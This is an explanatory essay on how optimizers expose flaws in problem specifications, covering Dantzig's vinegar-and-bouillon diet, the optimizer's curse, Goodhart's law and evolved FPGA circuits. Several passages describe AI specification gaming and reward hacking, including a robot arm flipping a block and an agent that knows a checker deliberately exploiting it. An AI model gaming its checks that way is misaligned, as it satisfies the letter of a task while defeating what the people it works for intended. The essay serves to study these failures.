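# Optimized solutions that reveal flaws in their own problem specification

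## What a specification leaves out: the diet that called for vinegar

In optimization, a person writes down what counts as better, which limits apply and how to judge a candidate. A procedure, now almost always a computer program, then searches for the candidate that scores highest. Sometimes the winner is useless or even dangerous, although the program made no mistake, because the written problem differed from the one its author had in mind. Such solutions often show where the written problem went wrong. Engineers and mathematicians have run into them since the first years of electronic computing, and AI systems that write programs and prove theorems now produce them too.

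An early case comes from George Dantzig (1914–2005), the American mathematician known as the father of linear programming. In the interview *George Dantzig*, he told Lustig that a linear program is a system of linear inequalities plus a linear quantity to optimize. He proposed the simplex method to solve such problems in 1947, and one of its first tests was to find the cheapest diet that keeps a person healthy. The economist George Stigler had published data on 77 foods and nine nutritional requirements, along with a good guess at the answer. Nine clerks with desk calculators spent about 120 working days on the exact solution, which came to $39.69 a year, 24 cents below Stigler's figure. Nobody was supposed to eat this diet, and Stigler had written of his own minimum-cost diets that "no one recommends these diets for anyone, let alone everyone."

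### The computer's menus

A few years later Dantzig did mean to eat the answer. He had moved to the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, and his doctor had told him to lose weight. He described what followed in "The Diet Problem", an essay of 1990 in the journal *Interfaces*, from which Conversable Economist's *When George Dantzig Optimized His Personal Diet Problem* (2025) quotes long passages. Cost no longer mattered. Dantzig wanted fewer than 1,500 calories a day and no hunger, so he needed a number to stand for the feeling of being full. After much thought he settled on the weight of a food minus the weight of the water in it. In symbols, with $x_j$ for the daily amount of food $j$, the problem had roughly this form:

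$$\text{maximize } \sum_j d_j x_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j c_j x_j \le 1500, \quad \sum_j a_{ij} x_j \ge b_i \ \text{ for each nutrient } i, \quad x_j \ge 0.$$

Here $d_j$ is the dry weight of one unit of food $j$, $c_j$ is its calories, $a_{ij}$ is its content of nutrient $i$, and $b_i is the amount of that nutrient a person needs. Data on more than 500 foods went into RAND's IBM 701 on punched cards. Dantzig's colleague Ray Fulkerson asked him if he was crazy, saying that people solved models for others to follow rather than themselves.

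Dantzig's wife Anne had agreed to cook whatever diet the machine produced, starting that evening. When she telephoned around five to ask what it was, he read her a list that she found "a bit weird but conceivable" until the last item, 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig's data source listed vinegar as a very weak acid with a water content of zero, so the model counted every ounce of it towards fullness. Versatile Vinegar's *White Distilled Vinegar USDA Values* (2017) gives the US Department of Agriculture figure of 94.78 grams of water in every 100 grams of vinegar, so Dantzig's source overstated its dry weight about nineteen times. Instead of correcting the entry, Dantzig decided that vinegar was not a food and removed it from the list.

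The exact quantity is somewhat doubtful. Talking to Lustig, Dantzig remembered "a couple of gallons", which fits the model better. At the 18 kilocalories per 100 grams that Versatile Vinegar gives, a 1,500-kilocalorie limit allows a little over two gallons, while 500 gallons would contain about 340,000 kilocalories. Either the table also listed vinegar's calories as close to zero or the number was exaggerated in retelling, but the logic of the case is the same either way.

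The next day's menu looked plausible except for 200 bouillon cubes. At breakfast Dantzig dissolved four cubes in a cup of hot water and spat it out because it was pure brine. He called his doctor and asked why the nutritional requirements set no limit on salt. The doctor replied that none was necessary, since most people had enough sense not to eat too much of it. Dantzig then capped the cubes at three a day. By his account, this is how upper bounds on variables entered linear programming.

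If Dantzig had followed the menu, it could have killed him. Modern bouillon cubes weigh 4 grams or more and are generally 40 to 60% salt, according to *Sodium Reduction in Bouillon*. If those of the 1950s were similar, 200 of them held at least 320 grams of salt, or about 126 grams of sodium. *A Systematic Review of Fatalities Related to Acute Ingestion of Salt* (Campbell and Train, 2017) found four adults who died after swallowing an estimated 25 grams of sodium or less. They took the salt all at once, while Dantzig would have spread his over a day, but he would have eaten at least five times as much sodium.

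After Dantzig capped the cubes, the program returned a diet with two pounds of bran a day. Anne doubted that he would make it to the hospital if he ate that much, and offered him a couple of cupfuls, finely milled. Dantzig put an upper bound on bran. The next menu was almost identical, with two pounds of blackstrap molasses in place of the bran, apparently because the two foods have similar nutritional contents. Anne then told him she had found some good ideas in the printouts and would put him on her own diet. He lost 22 pounds.

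### The problem as written and the problem as meant

The *specification* is everything Dantzig gave the 701: the objective, the constraints, and the table of foods used to evaluate a menu. The *intent* is what he wanted, which was to get thinner without going hungry and, though he never wrote this down, to stay alive. An *optimizer* is any procedure that searches for high-scoring candidates. Dantzig used the simplex method, but an evolutionary algorithm or an AI system that looks for proofs is also an optimizer. A *checker* is the program, simulator or measurement that determines whether a candidate meets the specification. A problem is *misposed* if a solution can meet the specification without meeting the intent, or if the specification has no proper solution. The diet was misposed in the first way. If the table had listed zero calories for vinegar as well as zero water, and nothing else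 had limited the amount, the diet would have been misposed in the second way, because more vinegar would always have scored higher and no best menu would have existed.

A diet can be checked with a few lines of arithmetic. The checker looks up each item on the vinegar menu in the table and confirms that the total calories are within the limit, each nutrient reaches its minimum, and no quantity is negative. The simplex method also produces shadow prices for the constraints, which anyone can use to confirm that no other menu scores higher. The vinegar menu passed every check because it met every constraint as written. A second program or a roomful of clerks would have confirmed it again, because they would have used the same zero in the same column of the table.

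The doctor's remark about salt explains much of how such gaps arise. The nutritional requirements were minimums, which worked because the people using them judged for themselves when to stop. Wartime planners at the Pentagon similarly relied on hundreds of subjective ground rules. In the talk with Lustig, Dantzig gave the example "Go ask General Arnold which alternative he prefers." He counted replacing these rules with a single objective function among his main contributions, and he was right to, because nobody could compute a best plan without one. But when a function replaces the general's judgment, the formulas must already include any objection he would have raised.

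Researchers in AI call the result *specification gaming*. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define it as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of their examples, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm turned the block upside down. They attribute many such cases to false assumptions that nobody made on purpose, "details that simply never occurred to the designer." That explanation fits the salt but fits the vinegar less well, since Dantzig had thought about water content and built his objective on it, but had a wrong number for vinegar.

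Dantzig's repairs also tended to be narrower than the faults behind them. A cap on bouillon cubes does not limit salt, so any other salty food with a good score could have replaced them. The cap on bran did lead to a replacement in the next run. The specification needed a condition on how much of such foods a body can tolerate, and limits on two individual foods did not provide it. Because an optimizer selects the solution with the highest score, it tends to exploit whatever gaps remain.

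### Three places where a flaw can sit

The missing limit on salt was a flaw in the *statement of what is wanted*. The vinegar error was a flaw in the *model of the world*, because the data didn't misstate what Dantzig wanted but described vinegar incorrectly. His story has no example of a flaw in the *program that does the checking*, but a coding error could, for instance, make the program skip the calorie limit and approve a menu of 6,000 calories.

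*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes the same division. It proposes that developers of high-risk AI systems supply a mathematical guarantee of safety, made from a description of which effects are acceptable, a world model that predicts the effects of the system's outputs, and a verifier that produces a proof or a bound on the risk. The guarantee holds relative to the world model and the description, so if either is wrong, even a flawless verifier will certify the wrong thing. Much of the paper is about how to get those two right.

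The operating-system kernel seL4 provides some practical evidence of where flaws turn up when people take checking seriously. It comes with machine-checked proofs that its code does what its specification prescribes. *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions behind those proofs, including that the hardware works as the formal model predicts and that the proof-checking software judged this particular proof correctly. The developers consider an error in the proof checking very unlikely, and advise anyone who is worried about the proof to worry about the assumptions on hardware and unverified code. Their record supports this advice. They report that in more than 15 years nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code, while small defects have been found in the hardware assumptions, the compiler assumptions and the unverified boot code. They still test verified code,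 partly to find out whether the specification is what they intended. One kernel built by specialists is limited evidence about checkers in general, and many checkers are far weaker than theirs.

It is sometimes hard to tell whether a flaw is in the problem statement or in the model. Dantzig used dry weight as a measure of fullness, which could be described as asking for the wrong thing or as having a wrong theory of the stomach. Distinguishing where flaws occur is still useful because they need different repairs. A second, independently written checker can expose a bug in the original one, but it won't help with a missing limit on salt, which somebody has to think of, or a false entry in a table, which somebody has to compare with a bottle of vinegar.

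### Confirming a solution and understanding it

A solver reports some faults by itself. *A Note on Fixing Misbehaving Mathematical Programs* (McCarl, 1998) distinguishes models whose constraints contradict one another, models whose score can grow without limit, and models whose optimal solution is unrealistic. The solver flags the first two but reports the third as "optimal", and McCarl writes that finding the fault always requires expectations about what the numbers should look like. In *Optimization Tradecraft* (2008), Brown and Rosenthal, who had spent decades building such models for the military and for business, make the same complaint about bogus data and missing features. They recommend putting a bound on every decision and doing rough sums beforehand, which depends on someone knowing roughly what to expect. For example, a person who knows roughly how many cars there are can tell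 that a model is wrong if it shows a year's world steel production to be enough for 2.1 cars, or for 10 trillion.

*Confirming* a solution means establishing that it meets the specification and scores what it should, while *understanding* it means knowing which of its features make it score well, and why. McCarl shows how to reach that understanding using a model of two farms, in which one farm's corn yield is in pounds instead of bushels. The solver returns an optimal plan with no cattle on that farm, so McCarl draws up a budget for a single animal there to find out why. The animal brings in about $153 and eats $88 of corn and $40 of hay. That would leave a small profit, but it also takes up half a unit of land, which costs $8,080. Land on this farm is worth more than $16,000 a unit, compared with less than $100 on the other. Only an impossibly large crop could make it so valuable, which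 leads McCarl to the corn yield. All of these figures followed correctly from the model, and anyone could have confirmed them without noticing anything odd.

Anne Dantzig laughed at the vinegar without knowing why it was on the list, because she could read the menu and knew what supper is. Her husband needed to know why it was there to repair the model. Her judgement was also useful evidence because it had played no part in the search. *Thoughts on Human Models*, an essay on AI safety, argues that approval of a design is better evidence of its quality if the system that made the design had no model of what people approve of. The 701 had no such model, so its menus had not been fitted to Anne's taste, and a bad one was not particularly likely to look good to her.

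But the flaws became harder to spot as the menus improved. Anyone would reject 500 gallons of vinegar on sight, but Dantzig tasted the bouillon before rejecting it, and rejecting two pounds of bran requires knowing something about bran. Stigler's list had nine requirements, and he pointed out that the body needs many more nutrients, some of them probably still undiscovered. A menu that lacked one of those could have been worse than any of the others, but Anne would have cooked it because it met every constraint and might have looked like an ordinary supper.

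Suppose the 701 had printed its menus in a code that only an automatic kitchen could read. Nothing in the computation would have stopped a bad menu, because by the computation's standard it was the best one possible. The vinegar would have failed at delivery, because there was nowhere to put it, and the bouillon at the first sip. The missing nutrient would have gone unnoticed until Dantzig fell ill.

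## Why searching for the best solution finds the flaws

A specification can come through years of ordinary testing and still produce nonsense the first time somebody optimizes against it. Part of the explanation is only counting. Suppose one candidate in a million exploits a flaw. A tester who tries 1,000 candidates at random meets at least one of these with probability

$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{1000}\approx 0.001,$$

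or 0.1%. An optimizer that evaluates ten million random candidates misses them all with a probability of about $e^{-10}$, which is 1 in 22,000. Random testing is also better than what most specifications get. People tend to test candidates they could have come up with themselves, and nobody comes up with gallons of vinegar for supper.

Most optimizers need far fewer evaluations than blind sampling, because they use earlier scores to decide where to look next. Suppose a candidate is a row of 20 switches, and only one of the roughly one million possible settings exposes the flaw. Blind sampling takes about a million tries on average to find it. But if each correct switch raises the score a little, a program can flip the switches one at a time, keep every flip that helps, and find the flaw after 21 evaluations. The vinegar was a flaw of this kind, since every extra ounce counted towards fullness.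 If the score rises only when all 20 switches are right, the program can do little better than blind sampling.

A tester who triggers the flaw may still not notice it, because one odd score among 1,000 barely moves the average and looks like a glitch. An optimizer keeps only the top-scoring candidate, so if a candidate that exploits the flaw outscores the legitimate ones, the optimizer returns it.

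### How much of a winning score is error

Few specifications divide so neatly into honest candidates and exploits. More often every score is somewhat off. Write

$$S = V + E,$$

where $S$ is a candidate's score, $V$ is what it is really worth to the people who posed the problem, and $E$ is the error. Suppose that $V$ and $E$ are independent and that both follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An optimizer scores $N = 1{,}000$ candidates and picks the best.

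The variances add, so scores have variance 2 and standard deviation $\sqrt 2$. The largest of 1,000 standard normal draws is about 3.24 on average, so the winner scores about $3.24 \times 1.41 \approx 4.6$. Because the value $V$ and the error $E$ play identical roles in the sum, they have the same expected value when the sum is known to be $s$. Those two expected values add up to $s$, so each is $s/2$. The winner's value is therefore about 2.3, and the other 2.3 of its score is error.

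The average candidate has an error of zero, and only about one in ninety has an error as large as 2.3. The procedure searched only for high scores, but a large error is one of the two ways to get a high score.

The search was still useful, since a random candidate is worth 0 on average, but selecting on $V$ directly would have found a candidate worth 3.24. More searching widens the gap between score and worth, though slowly, because the expected maximum of $N$ standard normals never exceeds $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ and approaches it for large $N$. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses this classical result to analyse this kind of selection. With a million candidates, the winner scores about 6.9 and is worth about 3.4.

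The split depends on how widely values and errors vary. In general

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid S=s] = \frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_E^2}\, s,$$

with $\sigma_V$ and $\sigma_E$ for the two standard deviations. If errors vary three times as much as values, the best of 1,000 scores about 10.2 and is worth about 1.0.

### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave this effect its name. They had in mind analysts who estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Even if no estimate is biased, the recommended option will on average turn out worse than its estimate. The proof, as Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets it out, is short. Let $a$ be the option with the highest estimate and $b$ the one that is truly best, and write $\hat v$ for estimates and $v$ for true values. Then

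$$\hat v_a - v_a \;\ge\; \hat v_a - v_b \;\ge\; \hat v_b - v_b .$$

The left inequality holds because no option is truly better than $b$, and the right one because no option has a higher estimate than $a$. The last term averages zero because the estimates are unbiased, so the first term averages at least zero.

With three equally good options and independent normal errors, the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations of the estimates. With four options it is 1.03, and with ten it is 1.54. The disappointment shrinks when the options differ in true value, because a clearly better option tends to be chosen for that value. *The Optimizer's Curse* overstated how fast it shrinks. For three options spaced one standard deviation apart, the paper gave a disappointment of 0.22. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to The Optimizer's Curse* (2007) raised this to 0.54 after a consultant pointed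 out an error in their simulation model. Errors that all options share do less harm. If an oil company overestimates the size of a field, every plan for drilling it looks better than it is, but no plan gains an advantage over the others.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian. The analyst starts from a prior belief about how true values are spread, treats each estimate as noisy evidence, and chooses the candidate with the highest posterior mean. In the example with 1,000 candidates, this halves every score and leaves the same winner. That fits the statistician Andrew Gelman's remark in a blog post, also called *The optimizer's curse* (2026), that the optimizer is overestimating what its decisions will bring, not making bad ones. When some scores are less reliable than others, however, the correction can change the decision too. Suppose true values have mean 0 and variance 1. A score of 5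 with error variance 4 shrinks to 1, while a score of 3 with error variance 0.25 shrinks only to 2.4, so the candidate with the lower score is chosen.

The problem, which Ben-Haim raises with his students, is where to get these distributions. We usually have data on measurement noise but usually not on flaws in a specification, because anyone who knew that the vinegar row of the table was unreliable would have looked up the correct values.

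*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) shows the curse in an experiment where noise is the main problem. Language models rewrote their own instructions over many rounds. In each round, the program kept the best of four rewrites if it beat the current instruction on a small set of test questions. After the first round, only 4 to 39% of rewrites were real improvements, depending on the setting. With 16 test questions, the final instruction's score was 13 to 20 percentage points above its accuracy on 600 other questions. With 256 test questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The variance ratio above, adapted to candidates that share part of their error, predicted the fraction of a winner's lead that was real, with an average error of 0.064. It overestimated this fraction when the rewrites' true effects had heavy tails.

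### Errors that a second measurement repeats

Bias from noise is easy to correct by scoring the winner again on data that played no part in choosing it. In Hu and Tang's loops, 64 fresh questions removed the average bias, although a single estimate could still be off by about 6 points. Rescoring doesn't help when the error is in the model behind the score, because the new score contains the same error.

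*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) demonstrates this with algorithms that assign refugees to cities where they are likely to find work. Researchers usually train a model on past placements, use an optimizer to choose new placements based on it, and then use a model again to estimate how many more people would be employed. In the paper's simulation, no assignment could beat a random one, yet this method estimated gains of around 60%. Published estimates for real refugees range from 22 to 75%.

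The real programmes may well work, and one of the teams that the critique addressed has since shown gains with a method that needs no such model. But a method that estimates a 60% gain when the true gain is zero provides little evidence of whether they do. Splitting the data and training a separate model for the evaluation didn't solve the problem, because two models of the same kind tend to be wrong in the same places. Of the 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that the survey examined, 53 evaluated their decisions with a model, and 35 of those used the same model that had made the decisions.

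### Goodhart's law

Social scientists call a related idea Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Its usual wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms that the phrase covers.

In *regressional* Goodhart, the score is the true value plus an error ($S = V + E$), so selecting for a high score also selects for error. This occurs with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest variant to correct, because Bayesian shrinkage deals with it.

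In *extremal* Goodhart, a relationship that held among ordinary candidates breaks down among extreme ones. Sometimes the model was too simple, like a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve. In other cases the model was right for the region where people collected the data, but different rules apply outside it. For example, an instrument may measure wind speed correctly up to its design limit but give readings that are too low above it. This variant matters most for the kind of trouble Dantzig had, because an optimizer's answers are seldom ordinary, and data from the ordinary region may give no warning, however much of it there is.

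*Causal* Goodhart occurs when a score is correlated with value but the features that raise the score don't cause the value. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers are often long, so a program that has learned to grade answers may reward length. Selecting answers by its grades then yields longer answers that are no better.

*Adversarial* Goodhart requires another agent with its own goals. In the story of the cobra bounty, which may be a legend, British officials in India paid for dead cobras, and people started breeding them. A linear program can't do this because it has no goals, but a person or an AI system that knows how the checker works can deliberately exploit it.

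### When errors have heavy tails

When the errors were normally distributed, searching harder always found a better candidate, although that candidate was overrated. This result depends on the shape of the error distribution far from its centre. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential function of $x$, so enormous values are rare but not practically impossible.

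If the values stay standard normal but the error exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^3$ for every $x \ge 1$, the errors have a standard deviation of 0.87, slightly less than before. Their mean of 1.5 raises every candidate's score equally, so it doesn't affect which one wins. The rounded averages below compare the new winner with the earlier one.

| Candidates searched | Normal error: score | Normal error: worth | Heavy-tailed error: score | Heavy-tailed error: worth |
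|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 3.6 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 14 | 0.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 135 | 0.04 |

With ten candidates, the two cases look the same. With a million, the winner in the heavy-tailed case has a very high score but is worth hardly more than a random candidate. A score of 100 requires either an enormous value or an enormous error. One error in a million exceeds 100, while a normally distributed value exceeds even 5 only about three times in ten million, so a candidate that scores 100 does so because of error.

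Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if value and error are independent and the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the value's, the average value of candidates above a score threshold falls back to the average of all candidates as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is light enough and values have no upper limit, the average value grows without bound. They also examined two open reward models, programs trained to score the answers of language models, and found scores consistent with light tails. So learned scores don't always look heavy-tailed, and the limiting form of the heavy-tailed case can't occur when the score is bounded.

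*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) gives a rule of thumb for how much selection is too much when values lie between 0 and 1 and errors are heavy-tailed. Even if score and value have a correlation of 0.99, picking from less than the top 14% can be counterproductive. Picking safely from the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The paper also reports a simulation of a recommender system in which one wrong parameter made the score underestimate how easily users form habits. Across 100,000 settings of the recommender, score and true value had a correlation of 0.8. The setting with the highest score, 61,099, had a true value of 986, while another setting had a true value of 56,539.

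These theorems mostly assume that error and value are independent, which is doubtful for exploits. For example, two hundred bouillon cubes both raised the score and ruined the diet. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. When value and error are jointly normal and value varies more than error, harder selection still increases value. They also construct a heavy-tailed case in which large errors go with low values. Harder selection then drives value to its minimum, leaving the winner worse than a random pick. Value falls to that minimum faster when the error's tail is lighter, so the weight of the tail is an incomplete guide when error and value are linked.

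*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models an agent that maximizes a stand-in for the true objective. If the agent is capable enough, it does worse than one acting without any information, unless the stand-in contains an enormous amount of information about what people want. The paper proves that a suitable stand-in can still improve matters if the agent's capabilities are limited enough.

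### When the error has a ceiling

There is a good argument on the other side. All the bad cases involve candidates with very large errors. Suppose there are none, and every candidate's score lies within $\varepsilon$ of its true value. Let $\hat x$ be the candidate with the highest score and $x^*$ the one with the highest value, assuming that both exist. Then

$$V(\hat x) \;\ge\; S(\hat x)-\varepsilon \;\ge\; S(x^*)-\varepsilon \;\ge\; V(x^*)-2\varepsilon .$$

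The outer steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because nothing scores higher than $\hat x$. The chosen candidate is therefore at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than the best one. This bound does not depend on the number of candidates, so a longer search cannot push the loss above $2\varepsilon$. The loss can reach that limit. With $\varepsilon = 1$, a candidate worth 10 and a candidate worth 8 can both score 9, and the optimizer may return the one worth 8. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) derives a related bound for choosing among a language model's answers, in which the possible loss also grows with the scoring model's largest error.

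Such a ceiling is available when someone can measure every candidate. For example, if a person weighs ten parcels on scales accurate to a gram and picks the one with the highest reading, it is at most two grams lighter than the heaviest. Statistics can also provide a ceiling on error due to chance. If 1,000 finished programs each run on the same 10,000 randomly drawn test cases, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees with 99% probability that every measured pass rate is within 2.5 percentage points of the true rate, so the program with the highest measured rate is within 5 points of the best. This guarantee doesn't help if the test cases are wrong.

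A limit on the error of untested candidates has to come from knowing how fast the error can change. If the error changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance, and every candidate lies within distance $h$ of a tested one, no error exceeds the worst tested error plus $Kh$. Testing enough candidates is practical for one or two design variables, but a grid for twenty variables with ten settings each has $10^{20}$ points. Engineers can also limit the candidates to a region they have examined, as Dantzig's caps did on a small scale.

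All these methods compare the score with something people can measure or at least state, so none of them covers an unwritten condition like the limit on salt.

People usually measure the average error on ordinary candidates, which does not limit the error on any single candidate. A candidate that turns up once in a million draws and has an error of 1,000 adds only 0.001 to the average. Bastani and colleagues give an example without noise. The true benefit of a treatment rises in a straight line with the dose, up to 1 at a dose of 0.99, and then falls to 0 at a dose of 1. An analyst with unlimited data on random doses fits a straight line through the origin, with a typical (root-mean-square) error of about 0.06. The line slopes upwards, so the optimizer recommends a dose of 1, where the predicted benefit is 0.995 and the true benefit is 0. Moving the peak still closer to 1 can make the average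 error arbitrarily small without making the recommended dose any better. The largest error $\varepsilon$ stays close to 1, so the $2\varepsilon$ bound is close to 2, which guarantees nothing because the benefit never exceeds 1.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) works out what an average error does guarantee. It studies a language model that drafts $N$ answers and a reward model that picks the highest-scoring one. The guarantee depends on how often the language model produces good answers. Suppose that the answer people want appears once in a million drafts, and that the reward model's root-mean-square error on ordinary drafts is 0.001. The paper's lower bound then implies that, in some cases, any method of choosing loses at least 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, however much computation it uses. Picking the top-scoring answer can also give worse results as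 $N$ grows beyond some point. In the paper's tests on school mathematics problems, accuracy first rose with $N$ and then fell, while the reward model's scores kept rising.

Their alternative limits how strongly a high score can favour answers that the language model seldom gives, because the average error contains little information about those answers. They prove that the method's performance doesn't decline as $N$ grows. But the limit can also count against good answers that are rare, because the method can't easily distinguish an unusual design that works from an exploit.

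## Evolved circuits that use physics nobody modelled

Measuring every candidate limits the error, but only under the conditions of the measurement. A circuit that works in one room can fail in the next, because its behaviour depends on temperature, small differences between chips and electrical signals in the air. In the 1990s, researchers at the University of Sussex used evolutionary algorithms to design circuits and scored the candidates on real hardware, which ruled out simulation error. Some of the winning circuits still relied on physical effects that nobody had modelled, and on conditions that happened to hold in the laboratory.

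### A tone detector without a clock

*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes the first circuit evolved directly on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that users can rewire by writing bits into its memory. Thompson used a Xilinx XC6216, which has a 64 × 64 grid of cells. Each cell's bits determine which simple logical operation it performs and which signals it sends to its four neighbours. He used only a 10 × 10 corner of the grid, so a string of 1,800 bits, 18 for each cell, described a complete circuit. No string could damage the chip, so he didn't have to rule any out.

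The circuit had to distinguish two square-wave tones, one of 1 kHz (1,000 cycles a second) and one of 10 kHz. Ideally its output would stay at 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. An engineer would normally time the input against a clock, the steady pulse that keeps the parts of a digital circuit in step, or filter it with a resistor and a capacitor, but Thompson supplied neither a clock nor filter components. Each cell reacts in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the lower tone lasts a millisecond, at least 200,000 times as long. Many people thought the task was impossible.

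The search began with 50 random strings. For each one, a desktop computer configured the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and recorded $i_t$, the output voltage added up over burst $t$. With $S_1$ for the five bursts at 1 kHz and $S_{10}$ for the five at 10 kHz, the score was

$$F = \frac{1}{10}\left|\,k_1\sum_{t\in S_1} i_t \;-\; k_2\sum_{t\in S_{10}} i_t\,\right| .$$

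A circuit therefore scored well if its average output differed greatly between the tones, regardless of which tone produced the high voltage. To make the next generation, the algorithm copied the best string unchanged and bred the other 49 from parents chosen by rank. It combined parts of two parents' strings with a probability of 0.7 and flipped an average of 2.7 bits per string.

Thompson had already corrected this score before the successful run. When he set the constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ both to 1, slight measurement effects gave a positive score to circuits that merely copied their input to their output, and the search got stuck on them. He then chose constants that differ by less than 1%, so that such circuits would score zero. In earlier experiments he had recorded only whether the output was above or below the threshold between logical 0 and 1. Those experiments failed, and he concluded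 that the score has to reward very small improvements.

In the first generation, the best circuit put out a constant 5 volts and scored slightly above zero because of noise. After 220 generations, the best one roughly copied its input. By generation 1,400, its output was mostly high for one tone and mostly low for the other. By generation 3,500, the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope, apart from rare spikes that disappeared around generation 4,100. Thompson stopped at generation 5,000. The run had taken two to three weeks, at five seconds per candidate.

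As they evolved, the circuits produced waveforms that, in his words, "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". A logic gate is a small group of transistors that amplifies so strongly that its output usually ends up fully high or fully low. Designers follow rules about timing and feedback so that every gate settles before anything reads its output, which lets them treat the voltages as ones and zeros. The algorithm followed no such rules and scored whatever the transistors did, including their behaviour between the two extremes.

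### Cells with no path to the output

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson traced every route by which a signal could reach the output. About half the cells and wires had no such route. He then wrote a program that picked a cell at random, froze its output at 0 or 1, scored the circuit again, and left the cell frozen if the score had not dropped. Some cells had so little influence that the program detected it only after freezing several of them, so Thompson checked those by watching the oscilloscope for minutes at a time. He could not freeze any of the remaining 32 cells without worsening the circuit's performance.

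A few of these cells had no path to the output. Freezing one in the top left corner caused occasional stray pulses or a small delay. Freezing another, at the bottom right, severely degraded the circuit, even though that cell's result was not routed anywhere. Thompson wrote that these cells probably affected their immediate neighbours by some route other than the normal wiring, possibly the power supply lines or electromagnetic coupling.

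Retellings have made this story neater than it was. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of such anecdotes by researchers in the field, says Thompson disabled the disconnected elements because he assumed this would have no effect. Thompson's paper describes a systematic search that didn't rely on that assumption. According to Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits*, a popular account, the chip could no longer tell the tones apart if Thompson disabled any one of five separate cells. That may be true of the cell at the bottom right, but not of those at the top left.

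### Another temperature, another patch of silicon

While the algorithm ran, the chip's case was between about 26 and 36 °C, and the finished circuit worked perfectly throughout that range. It also had a good margin, with the output steady at 5 volts for any frequency above 4.5 kHz and at 0 volts for any below 1.6 kHz. Thompson then heated the chip to 43 °C with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows. The dividing line between high and low frequencies shifted, and one of the two tones no longer gave a completely steady output. The circuit's only time reference was the natural speed of its components, which changes with temperature.

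Thompson's circuit worked across a band of 10 degrees, which is narrower than engineers expect, but its performance declined gradually. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* says the circuit worked only in the specific temperature conditions of the lab, which is true only if those conditions include the whole band. In *The 'Evolvable Motherboard'*, Layzell (1998) put the normal range for integrated circuits at around 60 degrees either way. He also noted that the gates in Thompson's chip had a commercial temperature range, but the circuit built from them did not work across all of it.

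Thompson also loaded the final population into a different 10 × 10 region of the same chip. The best circuit's score fell by about 7%. Another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and after 100 more generations the algorithm restored perfect performance. Layzell, also at Sussex, wrote that the circuit "failed to work" on another chip or another area of the same one. The two accounts are compatible if working means producing a steady output, since a circuit can stop doing so while its score drops only a few per cent.

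The specification required different average voltages in response to two tones over a total of five seconds. It didn't cover other chips, other regions of the same chip, other supply voltages, temperatures outside the laboratory's range or operation for longer than the test. Anyone who wanted a part for a telephone would have expected it to work under all these conditions, so the problem was misposed for that purpose. It was not misposed in the same way, if at all, for Thompson, who deliberately left out the usual restrictions to see what the silicon could do. In the same paper, he called excessive tailoring to the exact conditions the outstanding problem with his method.

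### What Thompson and Layzell could explain

In 1999 Thompson and Layzell re-examined the circuit, first treating every cell as an ordinary logic gate. The resulting diagram had three parts, A, B and C, with feedback loops that break the rules of digital design. Many of the gates were of a kind, such as AND and OR, in which one input can fix the output regardless of the other. Whenever the incoming wave was high, gates like these cut every loop in A and B, and both parts stopped changing within 20 nanoseconds. Part C, which supplied the output, held a constant value.

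The output changed only when the input fell from high to low, and it depended on how long the input had just been high, which was 500 microseconds for the 1 kHz tone and 50 microseconds for the 10 kHz tone. The correct voltage appeared within 200 nanoseconds of the fall. The circuit was therefore responding to the length of the high pulse, although the diagram showed no activity in the circuit during that pulse.

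Thompson and Layzell found this hard to believe and looked for hidden activity. The chip's power consumption dropped to its resting level during a pulse. They also routed internal signals to an outside pin one at a time. This sometimes stopped the circuit from working, but they observed at least one signal from every loop while it still worked, and saw no activity during the pulse. In case some internal pulses were too brief to see this way, they built a detector for them out of two spare cells, and it detected none. A digital simulation never reproduced the behaviour, however they varied its delays and capacitances, and neither did a copy built from separate chips.

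They also traced the evolutionary run back to the first circuit that responded to frequency at all. After a pulse, its output oscillated at one of two speeds, depending on the pulse's length. Its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the slower speed, yet the two had identical logic diagrams. The circuits differed only in details such as the source of an input that a cell did not use. The difference in behaviour therefore came from a property of the chip that the diagram leaves out.

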